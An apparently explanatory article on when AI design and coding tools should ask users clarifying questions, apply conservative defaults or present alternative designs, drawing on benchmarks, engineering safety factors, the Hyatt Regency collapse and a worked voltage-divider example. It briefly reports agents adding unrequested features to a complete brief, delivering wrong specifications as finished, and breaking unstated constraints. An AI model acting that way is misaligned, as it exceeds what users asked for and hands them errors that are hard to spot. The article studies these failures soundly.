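The main model was GPT-6.1-Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program. In the text-only condition, it wrote the specification directly from the brief. With tools, it built the specification piece by piece, inspected the regions it had selected and looked at a picture of the result, but it had to assume any value the brief didn't give. In another condition, it had the same tools and could also ask a simulated user questions, each offering two to four concrete interpretations.

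Yang and Wang counted an outcome as right if the specification matched an accepted reading of the brief, or if the model refused an impossible brief. They also tallied the wrong specifications that the model delivered as finished, even if it had listed its assumptions. The table includes some later variations and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code.

| Program and condition | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered | Questions |
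|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, text only | 37 | 1 | – |
| Codex, text only, format errors reported back | 42 | 4 | – |
| Codex, tools, must assume | 44 | 6 | – |
| Codex, tools and source tags, must assume | 42 | 8 | – |
| Codex, tools, may ask | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Codex, tools and source tags, may ask about assumed values only | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Code, text only | 42 | 8 | – |
| Claude Code, tools, may ask | 46 | 4 | 7 |
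| Claude Code, tools and source tags, may ask about assumed values only | 47 | 3 | 5 |

Most of Codex's text-only failures were easy to see. On 12 solvable briefs, it produced an invalid file or refused the job. With tools, it delivered a valid specification for every solvable brief, which raised its score but also replaced some obvious failures with errors that a user could easily miss. The geometry tools may not account for much of the higher score, since the text-only model reached 42 with only feedback on its format errors.

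Five of the six wrong specifications came from briefs with a missing fact. The sixth came from a complete brief, but the model added solid mounting areas that nobody had requested. All six passed every rule in the system, because a wrong assumption can still define a solvable problem.

The effect of a wrong guess varied widely. One brief placed a gearbox bracket's two drive lugs at the top and bottom edges of a square face without specifying which axis pointed up. The model guessed wrong, and the optimized part had effectively no material to carry the intended load. On another brief, a wrong guess about the size of a load hardly affected the shape, because the stiffest layout for a single load on a linear structure doesn't depend on the load's size.

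When the model could ask questions, it corrected all six errors and made no new ones.

### What 59 questions bought

The model asked 14 questions about the seven incomplete briefs and 45 about 26 of the complete ones. Some of the 45 may have been reasonable. Yang and Wang did not check whether each brief contained the answer, and one of the six corrections was on a complete brief. But an engineer who has just written a full specification would soon tire of confirming it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding agents also struggle to tell underspecified instructions from complete ones.

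Claude Opus 5.5 could ask questions in the same way and had similar instructions, but it asked only seven, none of them about a complete brief. It delivered four wrong specifications. Two contained guesses that a question could have prevented. The other two used kilonewtons for force and millimetres for length but left the material's stiffness in megapascals, which made the material 1,000 times too stiff. Asking the user a question probably wouldn't have revealed that mistake. The two models' accuracy differed by only four briefs, which chance could explain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in how many questions they asked.

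Yang and Wang tested whether a model could identify which of its values needed checking by having it tag each item in the specification with its source. The tag was "stated" if the brief gave the value, "derived" if the model calculated it from numbers in the brief, "assumed" if the model chose it, and "answered" if it came from the user's reply. For the divider, the 5 V output would be tagged "stated", and a guess that the signal changes a few times a day would be tagged "assumed".

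In the condition with tags but no questions, the GPT model delivered eight wrong specifications, and in each one it had tagged a faulty item as assumed. But most of the right specifications also had tags, which made the tags less useful as a warning. Even ignoring the tags on materials, an engineer would have had to review 33 of the 47 delivered specifications to catch the eight wrong ones.

The restriction described earlier, which allowed questions only about assumed values, cut the number of questions from 59 to six but left three errors. With tags, the score rose from 42 to 47 when the model could ask those six questions, or almost one more right outcome per question. Unrestricted asking took 53 more questions and gained three more right outcomes, or about 18 questions for each one. Asking that many could still be worthwhile for a part that might collapse. These figures are rough, because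 a second run of the condition with tools and no questions scored 42 instead of 44, so differences of two or three outcomes may be noise.

### Why 50 out of 50 is an upper bound

The simulated user selected the interpretation that matched the reference specification. If none matched, it said so and supplied the missing facts, so even a badly framed question got a perfect answer. A real engineer might not know how the sensor arm attaches because nobody has designed the robot's frame yet, or might pick the closest option without noticing that it was wrong.

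The comparison also overstates the benefit of asking because the model that could not ask was told to guess, so it was almost bound to fail on some of the incomplete briefs. A tool that stopped and reported what was missing would have delivered fewer wrong specifications without asking anything, although Yang and Wang would have counted each stop as a failure.

Deciding which specifications were wrong took judgement. Wang reviewed 41 contested results and accepted 19. Yang then judged the same 41 without seeing Wang's verdicts or which model and condition had produced each result, and agreed with Wang on 33. Five of the eight disagreements concerned square patches that represented round washers. Wang accepted them, but Yang rejected them because a square as wide as the washer has about 27% more area.

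The score remains perfect under either set of verdicts, but the improvement from asking falls from eight outcomes before the review to six under Wang's verdicts and five under Yang's. Wang and Yang had both built the system, and a language model had drafted the briefs and reference readings, so independent engineers might disagree more.

### Separating doubt from coding

*Ask or Assume?* tested asking for clarification on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with important details removed from the instructions. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent that could ask for those details resolved 61.2% of the issues, compared with 69.4% when one agent looked for missing information and another wrote the code. A later version of the paper found that this division of labour also worked with open-weight models.

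*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the experiment, reports a score of 54.8% for an agent that could not ask. Asking therefore added 6.4 percentage points, and separating the two jobs added another 8.2. The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. It resolved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% that the agent that could not ask resolved on those tasks. These figures imply that asking raised success from about 44% to 66% on the tasks where the system asked questions. The system was evidently fairly good at recognising when it didn't need help.

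With Kimi K2.6, the two-agent system also resolved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked on 87% of them and averaged 8.71 questions per task. Claude averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked. The extra questions apparently did not improve the result, although Kimi might have needed more help than Claude to reach the same score.

The same article describes ClarEval, a benchmark of 2,250 deliberately ambiguous programming problems. Models solved 8.94% of them from the ambiguous instructions and 89.02% after full clarification. The difference partly reflects how much information the researchers removed, since every problem had a gap that mattered. Only seven of the 50 structural briefs had such a gap, and everyday requests could fall anywhere between those two rates. A company therefore can't predict how much its users would gain from being asked without knowing how often their requests have such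 gaps.

### Which missing details get repaired

The kind of information that is missing also matters. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six underspecified versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or preparing a sales report. Each version left the goal, the context (the inputs and sources the agent needs) or the constraints (rules about what it may access or change) either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four programs, attempted every version three times.

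Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the benefit of asking is an estimate. Whenever an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the average result for the same model and program on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C)J + CF

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success on the complete version. A run succeeds if it completes the task and obeys every constraint. The table gives percentages of runs.

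| What was unclear | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Successful | Successful, estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
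| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Replies would help most when the goal is missing, because an agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask. When a constraint was missing instead, agents had no such reason, and they finished the task as often as they did with full information but never succeeded. Replies would have raised their success rate only to 3.2%. Since they would have succeeded about three times in four with complete information, the small gain implies that they asked in only about one run in 25.

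A limit on the divider's current is one such missing constraint. A checklist or a review of the open choices should help most in cases like this, because neither depends on the agent getting stuck.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the benchmark's design, in which agents received tools that broke the unstated rules and lost marks for using them. The estimates are also likely to overstate the benefit of asking, because they assume that a single question on any subject would restore all the missing information. An agent that asked about the file format would probably learn nothing about access rules.

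How often agents asked depended more on the program running the model than on the model itself. Across the six kinds of gap, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs inside the program NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% inside the other three. This fits the earlier finding that the same model asked three times as often inside Codex as inside OpenCode.

### When good answers do not help

A tool also has to turn the answers into a correct result. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty et al., 2026) tested this on formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program may receive and what it must return. They were written in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. For each of 189 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer and wrote a fuller description in English, which a second model translated into Lean. The simulated developer could see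 the reference specification but had to reply in ordinary language.

The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the Lean specification was valid and passed the benchmark's checks.

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
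| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |

Questions seem to have helped GPT-5.6 and Gemini, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6's gain runs from zero to 12.7 percentage points, and the intervals for the other three models include losses as well as gains. No model did better with a limit of ten questions than with a limit of three, even though the interviewer asked an average of about seven questions per task under the higher limit and about 2.6 under the lower one.

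Results on individual tasks changed more than the totals show. When allowed to ask up to ten questions, Sonnet 4.6 solved 26 tasks it had previously failed and failed 34 it had previously solved. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which Allaham and colleagues did not measure.

Without questions, 162 of Sonnet 4.6's specifications were valid Lean. With up to three questions, only 147 were, although a slightly higher share of the valid ones was correct. The researchers suspect that the useful information was lost when the descriptions were translated into Lean. The fuller descriptions seem to have been harder to express, especially the conditions on what a program must return. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar problem on the harder tasks, where its score fell from 51.9% to 39.5% when the interviewer could ask up to ten questions.

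Some of the improvements are doubtful too. In two of the examples Allaham and colleagues examined, the specification written without asking questions failed only because the checking software could not determine whether it was correct. The version written after asking questions passed partly because it was easier to check.

This problem should be milder for many engineering slots. If the user answers "115,200 bits per second", the tool can use that number directly to calculate the divider. An answer such as "it should be easy to repair" would need much more interpretation, and the Lean results are a better guide to cases like that.

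### Timing and interruption

The single agent in *Ask or Assume?* asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*. The two-agent system asked 41.8% early and 43.4% around the middle. Asking earlier may explain part of its advantage, since the agent had less finished work to undo. But agents may also ask late because a task is hard, and neither system had fixed times for asking, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

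The timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, described earlier, avoided this difficulty by fixing when the information arrived. Among models that attempted the same tasks, the rankings of which kinds of information lost the most usefulness with delay were similar, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 (1 means identical rankings). A developer could therefore reasonably choose the timing based on the kind of detail instead of tuning it separately for each model.

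It is less clear how much the interruptions bother people. Yang and Wang estimated the user's effort with a standard model that assigns a time to each keystroke, mouse movement and decision. In this model, choosing an answer takes about 2.7 seconds, with 1.35 to decide, 1.1 to point and 0.2 to click. The estimate leaves out the time needed to read the options, find out the answer or get back to the interrupted task, though it might be fair for someone who already knows how the sensor arm attaches.

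Yang and Wang recruited no engineers to test these assumptions, and Allaham and colleagues had no human developers. Among the systems discussed so far, the most direct human evidence comes from the ten people who answered ClarifyGPT's questions. The programs improved, but that doesn't show whether these people would have tolerated the questions in daily work.

Repeated questions would probably annoy people most, and a tool could avoid many of them by remembering earlier answers. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* presents a benchmark that tests 12 models with and without a user's history and counts the turns they need to finish a task. It also proposes a filter to decide when the history should apply. A divider tool would need such a filter too, because a user who has built five battery-powered sensors may want the sixth to run from the mains.

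## When should the tool choose a conservative default?

A tool that doesn't ask the user about missing requirements still has to choose a value for each one. Engineers have long had the same problem and have developed rules for choosing values that are unlikely to do harm.

### Requirements nobody writes down

Some requirements apply even though the specification leaves them out. *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the definition in ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, of a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". A need is generally implied if people assume it by custom or common practice. For example, the divider must not burn out the microcontroller's pin, even though the request doesn't mention damage.

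The quality researcher Noriaki Kano called properties like this "must-be" qualities. Users barely notice them when they are present but are dissatisfied when they are missing. Kano distinguished them from qualities where more is always better, such as battery life. A tool can choose a default for a must-be quality more easily than for battery life, because users differ on how much battery life they need.

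Customs also differ between organisations. Engineers at a smoke-alarm company may all assume that a new circuit will run for years on one battery, while engineers at a laboratory that powers everything from the mains may never think about battery life. A tool built for the smoke-alarm company can use its customs as defaults, but a general-purpose tool doesn't know which customs apply.

### Safety factors and derating

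Structural engineers allow for what they don't know with a safety factor. They multiply the largest load they expect in service by this factor and design the part to withstand the result. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* sets the factor against breaking at 1.50 for metal parts that will be tested and 2.00 for those that won't. If the largest expected load is 1,000 newtons, an untested metal part must withstand 2,000 newtons and a tested one 1,500. The factors for bonded joints are higher, at 1.73 with testing and 2.30 without.

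Engineers can also divide the allowance by its cause. ECSS (2019), a European space standard, has one factor for how well a mathematical model represents the real structure and another for how much an immature design may still change. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes margins as allowances for uncertainty that a project typically uses up as it proceeds. A design tool could likewise start with a wide margin and narrow it whenever the user supplies a fact.

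According to the European standard ECSS (2008), a safety factor allows for uncertainty in loads, materials and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort".

The equivalent for electronic parts is derating. RADC, a US Air Force research centre, defines it as keeping the electrical, thermal and mechanical stresses on a part below its rated limits. If a resistor is rated for 125 milliwatts and the derating factor is 50%, the designer may run it at up to 62.5 milliwatts. The US Navy's NAVSEA points out that derating also protects parts from stresses nobody foresaw.

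NASA generally sets derating rules once for each type of part and applies them to all its space flight equipment, so designers don't have to choose a margin each time. Under the practice described in NASA's *Part Electrical Stress Analysis* (2000), engineers calculate the worst-case stress on every part, and a part that breaks the derating rule needs a formal waiver. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* similarly sets minimum factors but allows lower ones if a risk assessment justifies them. A design tool could likewise apply its defaults everywhere and record a reason for each exception.

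### Open values need an owner

Engineers often write "to be determined" where a specification lacks a value. The NASA handbook recommends doing this as little as possible. It is better to write a best estimate, mark it "to be resolved", and record the reason for it, what would settle it, who is responsible, and the deadline. For the divider, the entry might list the supply tolerance as 10%, note that this is a guess, and assign the board's designer to check the sensor's data sheet before ordering parts.

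The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on July 17, 1981 shows what can happen when no one is responsible for an unresolved design detail. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reported 113 deaths and 186 injuries, and a later court ruling put the death toll at 114.

One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original drawings, the same steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of both walkways, so each walkway passed its load straight to the rods. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced them with two sets of rods, so the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one. This change roughly doubled the load on the connections between the upper beams and the rods.

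Even before the change, the connection had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. The investigators concluded that the original connection would still have carried the load on the day of the collapse, so the code's safety margin was enough to cover the first mistake but not both. When the walkways fell, the load on a fourth-floor connection was at most 31% of what a connection designed to the code should have withstood.

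The engineers later lost their licences and appealed. The appeal court ruled against them in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), which explains why nobody designed the connection. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he had meant the fabricator to design it. But his final drawings omitted loads noted in his early sketches, and the fabricator assumed that the connection shown in the final drawings was already designed. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) concludes that either side could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

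A note saying "fabricator to design this connection" would have cleared up that misunderstanding, but it might not have prevented the collapse, because making someone responsible for a check helps only if they do it. When a technician asked about the change in the rods, Duncan replied that the new arrangement was basically the same. The contractor, engineer and architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed.

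AI design tools can cause the same confusion, because a guessed resistor value looks exactly like a calculated one on a circuit diagram.

### Centring the divider

To choose a margin, an engineer lists what can vary, estimates how far, and keeps the design as far as possible from every limit. Suppose the sensor's supply may drift by 10% in either direction. If r is the divider's ratio, the input can be anywhere between 4.5r and 5.5r volts. It clears the 2.31 V logic threshold by at least 4.5r − 2.31 and stays below the 3.6 V damage limit by at least 3.6 − 5.5r. Raising r increases the first margin and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

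4.5r − 2.31 = 3.6 − 5.5r

This gives 10r = 5.91, so r = 0.591, with about 0.35 V of margin on each side. The earlier compromise of 0.60 leaves 0.39 V above the threshold but only 0.30 V below the damage limit. Standard resistors of 27 kΩ (upper) and 39 kΩ (lower) give the ratio of 0.591.

The answer doesn't depend on the guess of 10%. For any drift that is equal in both directions, the equation still reduces to 10r = 5.91, and the circuit works until the drift reaches nearly 22%. With this default, the tool can usually skip asking about supply tolerance.

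The answer depends on the drift being symmetrical. If the supply can fall to 4.5 V but never rises above 5 V, the best ratio is 0.622, with 0.49 V on each side. Choosing equal margins also assumes that both failures are equally serious, but software can often recover from a misread signal and can't repair a burnt-out pin. With symmetrical drift, someone who cares more about the pin could choose a ratio of 0.57, which leaves about 0.47 V below the damage limit and 0.26 V above the threshold.

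### Corners and statistics

The resistors and the microcontroller's supply, which sets the logic threshold, also vary. Suppose each can be off by 5%. Corner analysis tests a design at every combination of the extreme values. Including the sensor's supply, four quantities can each be high or low, so there are 16 corners. With a ratio of 0.591, the smallest noise margin at any corner is 0.12 V. It occurs when the sensor's supply and the lower resistor are at their minimum and the upper resistor and the microcontroller's supply are at their maximum.

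This method finds the worst case only if increasing each quantity always moves the result in the same direction, as it does here. If a circuit performs worst at a moderate temperature, testing only at the hottest and coldest extremes will miss the worst case.

A design with room to spare can meet its requirements at every corner with only small changes. In *White-Box Reasoning*, Chen, Li and He (2025) had the model Gemini 2.0 Flash adjust an amplifier using feedback from a simulator. After five rounds, the amplifier met all five targets under typical conditions and drew 116.4 microamps against a limit of 200. A sixth round extended the design to all the corners. Of the main component sizes, only one capacitor changed, from 1.0 to 0.9 picofarads. A tighter design can require a bigger compromise, as when the developers of the amplifier described earlier lowered its gain target for tests at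 several corners.

Corner analysis assumes that every variation is at its worst at once, which may be very unlikely. Statistical tolerance analysis accounts for this. A common version, root-sum-square, takes the square root of the sum of the squared effects of each variation. In the divider with a ratio of 0.591, variation in the sensor's supply can reduce the noise margin by 0.296 V, variation in the threshold by 0.116 V and variation in each resistor by 0.060 V. The combined reduction is 0.33 V, which leaves 0.32 V of the normal margin of 0.645 V.

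A design can be acceptable under one method but not the other. For example, a designer might want a ratio of 0.55 because the sensor's supply sometimes surges by 30%. The table shows how that design's noise margin changes when the sensor's supply falls by up to 10%.

| Ratio | Everything at its worst | All variations combined statistically | Sensor supply at its lowest, the rest combined statistically |
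|---|---|---|---|
| 0.591 | 0.12 V | 0.32 V | 0.21 V |
| 0.55 | −0.06 V | 0.13 V | 0.03 V |

With a ratio of 0.55, the circuit fails the corner test but passes the statistical one. If each tolerance represents three standard deviations and the errors are independent and normally distributed, about one unit in 740 will have less than the statistical margin. A company making thousands of cheap sensors might well accept that rate.

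But the errors aren't always independent. When a battery runs down, the supply voltage falls in every unit, so it is safer to assume the lowest supply voltage and combine only the other variations. That calculation, in the last column, leaves almost nothing at a ratio of 0.55. A tool that doesn't know how many units the user will build should therefore use the worst case when that has little downside, as at 0.591, and state any statistical assumption it has to make.

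### Which direction is conservative?

The divider's ratio has a sensible middle value, but the resistor size is harder to choose because reducing one risk can increase another. Low resistance improves speed and reduces noise, while high resistance saves battery power and gives some protection if the sensor stays on while the microcontroller is off. In that case, 20 kΩ lets at most 0.25 milliamps into the pin, and 2 MΩ lets in at most 2.5 microamps. The instruction "choose a conservative value" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harm to avoid.

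Software has the same conflict. Checking every input makes a program more robust but leaves more code to maintain. Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, compared prompts that requested different qualities. Compared with a prompt that mentioned no qualities, one line asking for error handling made the programs 2.5 times as long, and a detailed paragraph made them 2.8 times as long.

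Even when the harms are clear, there are two ways to be cautious. A tool can limit the worst outcome, or it can limit the worst regret, the shortfall from the best design for that user. The choices can differ when some situations are bad whatever the tool does. Suppose the device may end up on a quiet bench or in an electrically noisy factory, with these illustrative losses:

| Divider | Loss on the bench | Loss in the factory | Worst loss | Worst regret |
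|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resistance | 6 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| High resistance | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |

Limiting the worst outcome favours low resistance, because its largest loss is 20, compared with 22 for high resistance. But the factory user does badly with either divider, and choosing low resistance saves that user 2 while the bench user loses 6 in wasted battery, so limiting the worst regret favours high resistance.

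Regret is usually the better guide for a default, because it counts only the harm that a different choice would have avoided. However, a design's regret depends on which other designs the tool has considered. If the tool adds a shielded version with a loss of 7 on the bench and 10 in the factory, the worst regret rises to 10 for low resistance and 12 for high resistance. Low resistance now ranks ahead of high resistance, although the losses for both are unchanged. Limiting the worst outcome avoids this problem and suits cases where somebody has to guarantee a minimum, as in building codes.

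### Does it help to spell out default qualities?

A company can write its defaults into the instructions a model receives with every request. Pereira tested a version of this on 164 short Python problems, using a fixed version of GPT-5.4. Each prompt asked for good performance, error handling, readability or code without "smells" (patterns that suggest poor structure). For each quality, one prompt used a single line, another used a paragraph based on the software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, and a third presented that paragraph's content as structured data. Each prompt had ten wordings.

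The table shows results for the single line and the paragraph. "Style warnings" is the number of breaches of coding conventions per ten lines, as counted by an automatic checker. The extended tests use more inputs than the benchmark's original tests.

| Quality requested | Style warnings, one line | Style warnings, paragraph | Passed extended tests, one line | Passed extended tests, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
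| Performance | 0.88 | 0.69 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Error handling | 0.57 | 0.42 | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| No code smells | 0.67 | 0.53 | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Readability | 0.60 | 0.55 | 84.9% | 84.8% |

The paragraphs made the code tidier and its tidiness less dependent on the prompt's wording, but they did not make the programs work better. The structured version had much the same effect, so a company can use whichever format suits its other software.

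The drop in error handling from 81.0% to 76.0% may not be a real loss of quality. The benchmark requires an exact output for each input, so a program that rejects a doubtful input with an error message can fail a test even if a careful engineer would prefer it. Pereira's data don't show how much of the drop comes from better protection and how much from ordinary mistakes. But for a company whose other software needs an answer every time, the extra error messages would be a fault.

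A short instruction seems to provide most of the benefit. With no quality requirement, there were 1.85 style warnings per ten lines. One line asking for readability reduced this to 0.60, and the full paragraph reduced it to 0.55. Some of the first drop occurred because the programs got longer, which spread the warnings over more lines. Allowing for length, the number of warnings fell by about 40%. Pereira included the prompts without a quality requirement only for context and did not statistically test the difference between them and the others.

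Adding every default to the prompt would also be wasteful. In the study described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt omitted them. A company could leave out defaults that the model already follows, as long as it tests for them after every model update.

### The case for and against defaults

Defaults take none of the user's attention at first, and they work when nobody is available to answer a question. They suit choices that are easy to reverse, such as which two resistors to put on a test board. They are also the obvious option when one value works in nearly every situation, as the centred ratio does. The structural designs described earlier, which were optimized for several readings at once, made many questions unnecessary for the same reason.

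The main drawback of a conservative default is that over-design is harder to notice than failure. A part twice as heavy as it needs to be may stay in production for years. Margins also multiply when several people add them without telling each other. Suppose an engineer expects a load of 667 newtons and enters 1,000 to be safe. A tool that then applies a factor of 2.00 will design for 2,000 newtons, three times the expected load. To avoid this, the tool needs to know whether a number already includes a margin, so this is a good question to ask.

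Caution can also lead a tool to add things nobody requested, such as the solid mounting areas one agent added to a complete brief. Each addition may be defensible, but the user has to pay for it, test it and maintain it. The safer approach is to use defaults for the slots the design has to fill anyway and offer extra features separately.

### What an assumption note should contain

If a default rests on a guess that could matter, the tool should tell the user. A useful note gives the value, the reason for it, how to change it and what effect a change would have.

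| Part of the note | Example for the divider |
|---|---|
| Value | 27 kΩ and 39 kΩ |
| Reason | The input stays in range if the supply drifts by 10%, and it is fast enough for a serial link. Nobody specified a battery. |
| Effect of changing it | These resistors would drain a 220 mAh battery in about four months if the signal stayed high. Resistors ten times larger would make it last over three years but would pick up more noise. |
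| How to change it | Use 270 kΩ and 390 kΩ. Nothing else on the board has to change. |

The effect is probably the most important part of the note. Someone who has never designed a divider will learn little from "27 kΩ", but may see "four months" and remember that the device has to last two years. If the choice will become hard to reverse, the note should also include an owner and a deadline, as NASA recommends for estimates.

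None of the studies described so far measured whether users read such notes, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, and three sets of reviewers stamped the drawings for the Hyatt walkways.

Long lists are likely to make this worse. In the test of 50 structural briefs, the model marked so many values as assumed that the marks were of little use as a warning. NASA's *Incomplete, Missing, Or Unclear Software Requirements* treats more than ten unresolved items in a requirements document as a warning sign. That threshold concerns the state of the project, not how many items people will read, but it would also be a reasonable upper limit for a list of assumptions. The tool should list the assumptions with the largest effect on the design first and leave out any that would not change it.

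For the few assumptions that could do serious harm if wrong, the tool shouldn't depend on the user reading a note. The NASA handbook requires engineers to confirm assumptions before they baseline a document (fix the version that later work will rely on). A design tool could likewise let the user simulate the divider and build it on a test board right away, but hold any large order until somebody has confirmed how the device gets its power.

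## When should the tool show alternatives?

A user can easily confirm that a device runs on a battery, but will find it much harder to say how many microamps one sensor input may draw. Many people who need a divider have never had a reason to think about that limit. They could probably still choose at once between a divider that drains the battery in four months and one that lets it last three years.

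*On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), a study of recommendation software, gives two reasons why comparing options can work better than asking people for their preferences. People find it hard to put precise numbers on their preferences, and behavioural economics research suggests that they often form preferences only while making a decision.

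The difficulty is deciding which designs to show, because even two resistors allow thousands of combinations.

### The Pareto front

Engineers usually narrow the choice by listing their objectives and keeping only the designs on the Pareto front. A design is on the front if no other design is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are speed and low current, the three resistor pairs in the first table (20 kΩ and 30 kΩ, and the pairs ten and a hundred times larger) are all on the front, because each larger pair draws less current but is slower.

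The Pareto front depends on which criteria are on the list. Suppose the list contains speed and voltage margin but not current, and the tool compares the earlier default of 27 kΩ and 39 kΩ with 270 kΩ and 390 kΩ. The larger pair is slower and has slightly less margin, because a leak of 0.1 microamps through the pin shifts its input by 16 millivolts, compared with 1.6 for the smaller pair. The tool would discard the larger pair because it is worse on both criteria, even though a battery user needs its lower current.

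Brill (1979) warned in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that if a model omits something important, the best plan may lie off the Pareto front, in the "inferior region". Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) point out in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* that designs on the front can also be nearly identical. Picking a few of them therefore doesn't guarantee the user a real choice.

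### Accepting a slightly worse score

The larger resistors reduce the 0.35 V margin by 16 millivolts, which is less than 5%. A tool that allows a 5% loss of margin could therefore offer a divider that draws a tenth of the current, even if the user never said that current mattered.

Many solutions can score almost equally well on a model's objectives and still be drastically different, and some of them may be much better on a concern that the model leaves out. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) describes a method that looks for a small number of these solutions and lets people judge them.

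Their version, called Hop, Skip and Jump, starts by finding the cheapest plan. It then solves a second problem:

minimise Σ X_b over all b in K, subject to cost ≤ c* + a

Here c* is the lowest possible cost, a is the extra cost the planner will accept, and K lists every variable that was above zero in an earlier plan. All the original constraints still apply. The solver now minimizes its use of the earlier choices, so it moves to options the earlier plans left out. Each new plan adds its own variables to K, and the process continues until there are enough alternatives or no new ones appear. Chang and colleagues tried this with cost allowances of 5% and 10% on a wastewater system, where the variables were the locations and sizes of treatment plants and sewers.

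*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a study of power networks, notes that near-optimal solutions may differ by much less than the uncertainty in the problem itself, which suggests that uncertainty as a reasonable limit for the allowance. A 5% error in one of the divider's resistors moves the voltage by about 60 millivolts, so it makes little sense to reject a design over a difference of 16 millivolts.

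The tool also needs a way to measure how much designs differ, and this determines which alternatives the user sees. Hop, Skip and Jump wouldn't work directly on the divider, which always uses both of its resistors, but a tool could look for the largest change in total resistance instead. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2024) points out that modellers must choose which features to vary without knowing which trade-offs matter in practice. It proposes showing people a tentative set of alternatives, inferring their preferences from how they explore it, and searching again for alternatives that match those preferences. The evidence so far is a synthetic experiment on Portugal's energy system.

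### Quality-diversity search

A later family of methods, quality-diversity search, looks for many good designs of different kinds in a single run. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few properties. The algorithm divides each property into bands to form a grid and places some random designs in the cells that match their properties. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell, randomly changes a copy of its design, and measures the result. The new design goes into its matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring design.

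For a robot, the result might be the fastest design for each combination of height and weight. Unlike a Pareto front, the grid keeps a tall, heavy robot even if a smaller one is faster, because someone may need a tall one. Empty cells can also show the user which combinations are out of reach. For example, a grid of dividers sorted by current and speed would have no design with both very low current and very high speed.

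MAP-Elites still needs somebody to name the properties. *FocusGen* (2026) similarly criticises several AI design tools that let people vary chosen dimensions, because the tools help with "known unknowns" but can't reveal a concern the designer never thought to look for. Modelling to generate alternatives has a slight advantage because it can measure differences in the parts of the design itself. A battery user may then notice the consequences of a change the tool made for no particular reason.

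### Why the best pair leaves out the best design

These searches can produce hundreds of candidates, but the user will look at only a few. Showing the designs with the highest expected value can be a poor choice.

We can define the value of each divider in the earlier loss table as 10 minus its loss. For a battery user, the low-, middle- and high-resistance dividers have values of 0, 7 and 10. For a mains user, the values are 10, 8 and 6. If there is a 30% chance that the user has a battery, the expected values are 7.0, 7.7 and 7.2, so the middle divider is the best single choice.

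Suppose the tool shows two dividers and the user picks the better one for their device. The second column of the table gives the expected value of that pick. The third gives the expected value if the tool instead uses the pick as information about the device and builds whichever divider then looks best, even if it wasn't one of the two shown.

| Dividers shown | User gets their pick | Tool builds the best design after seeing the pick |
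|---|---|---|
| Middle and high | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Low and middle | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Low and high | 10.0 | 10.0 |

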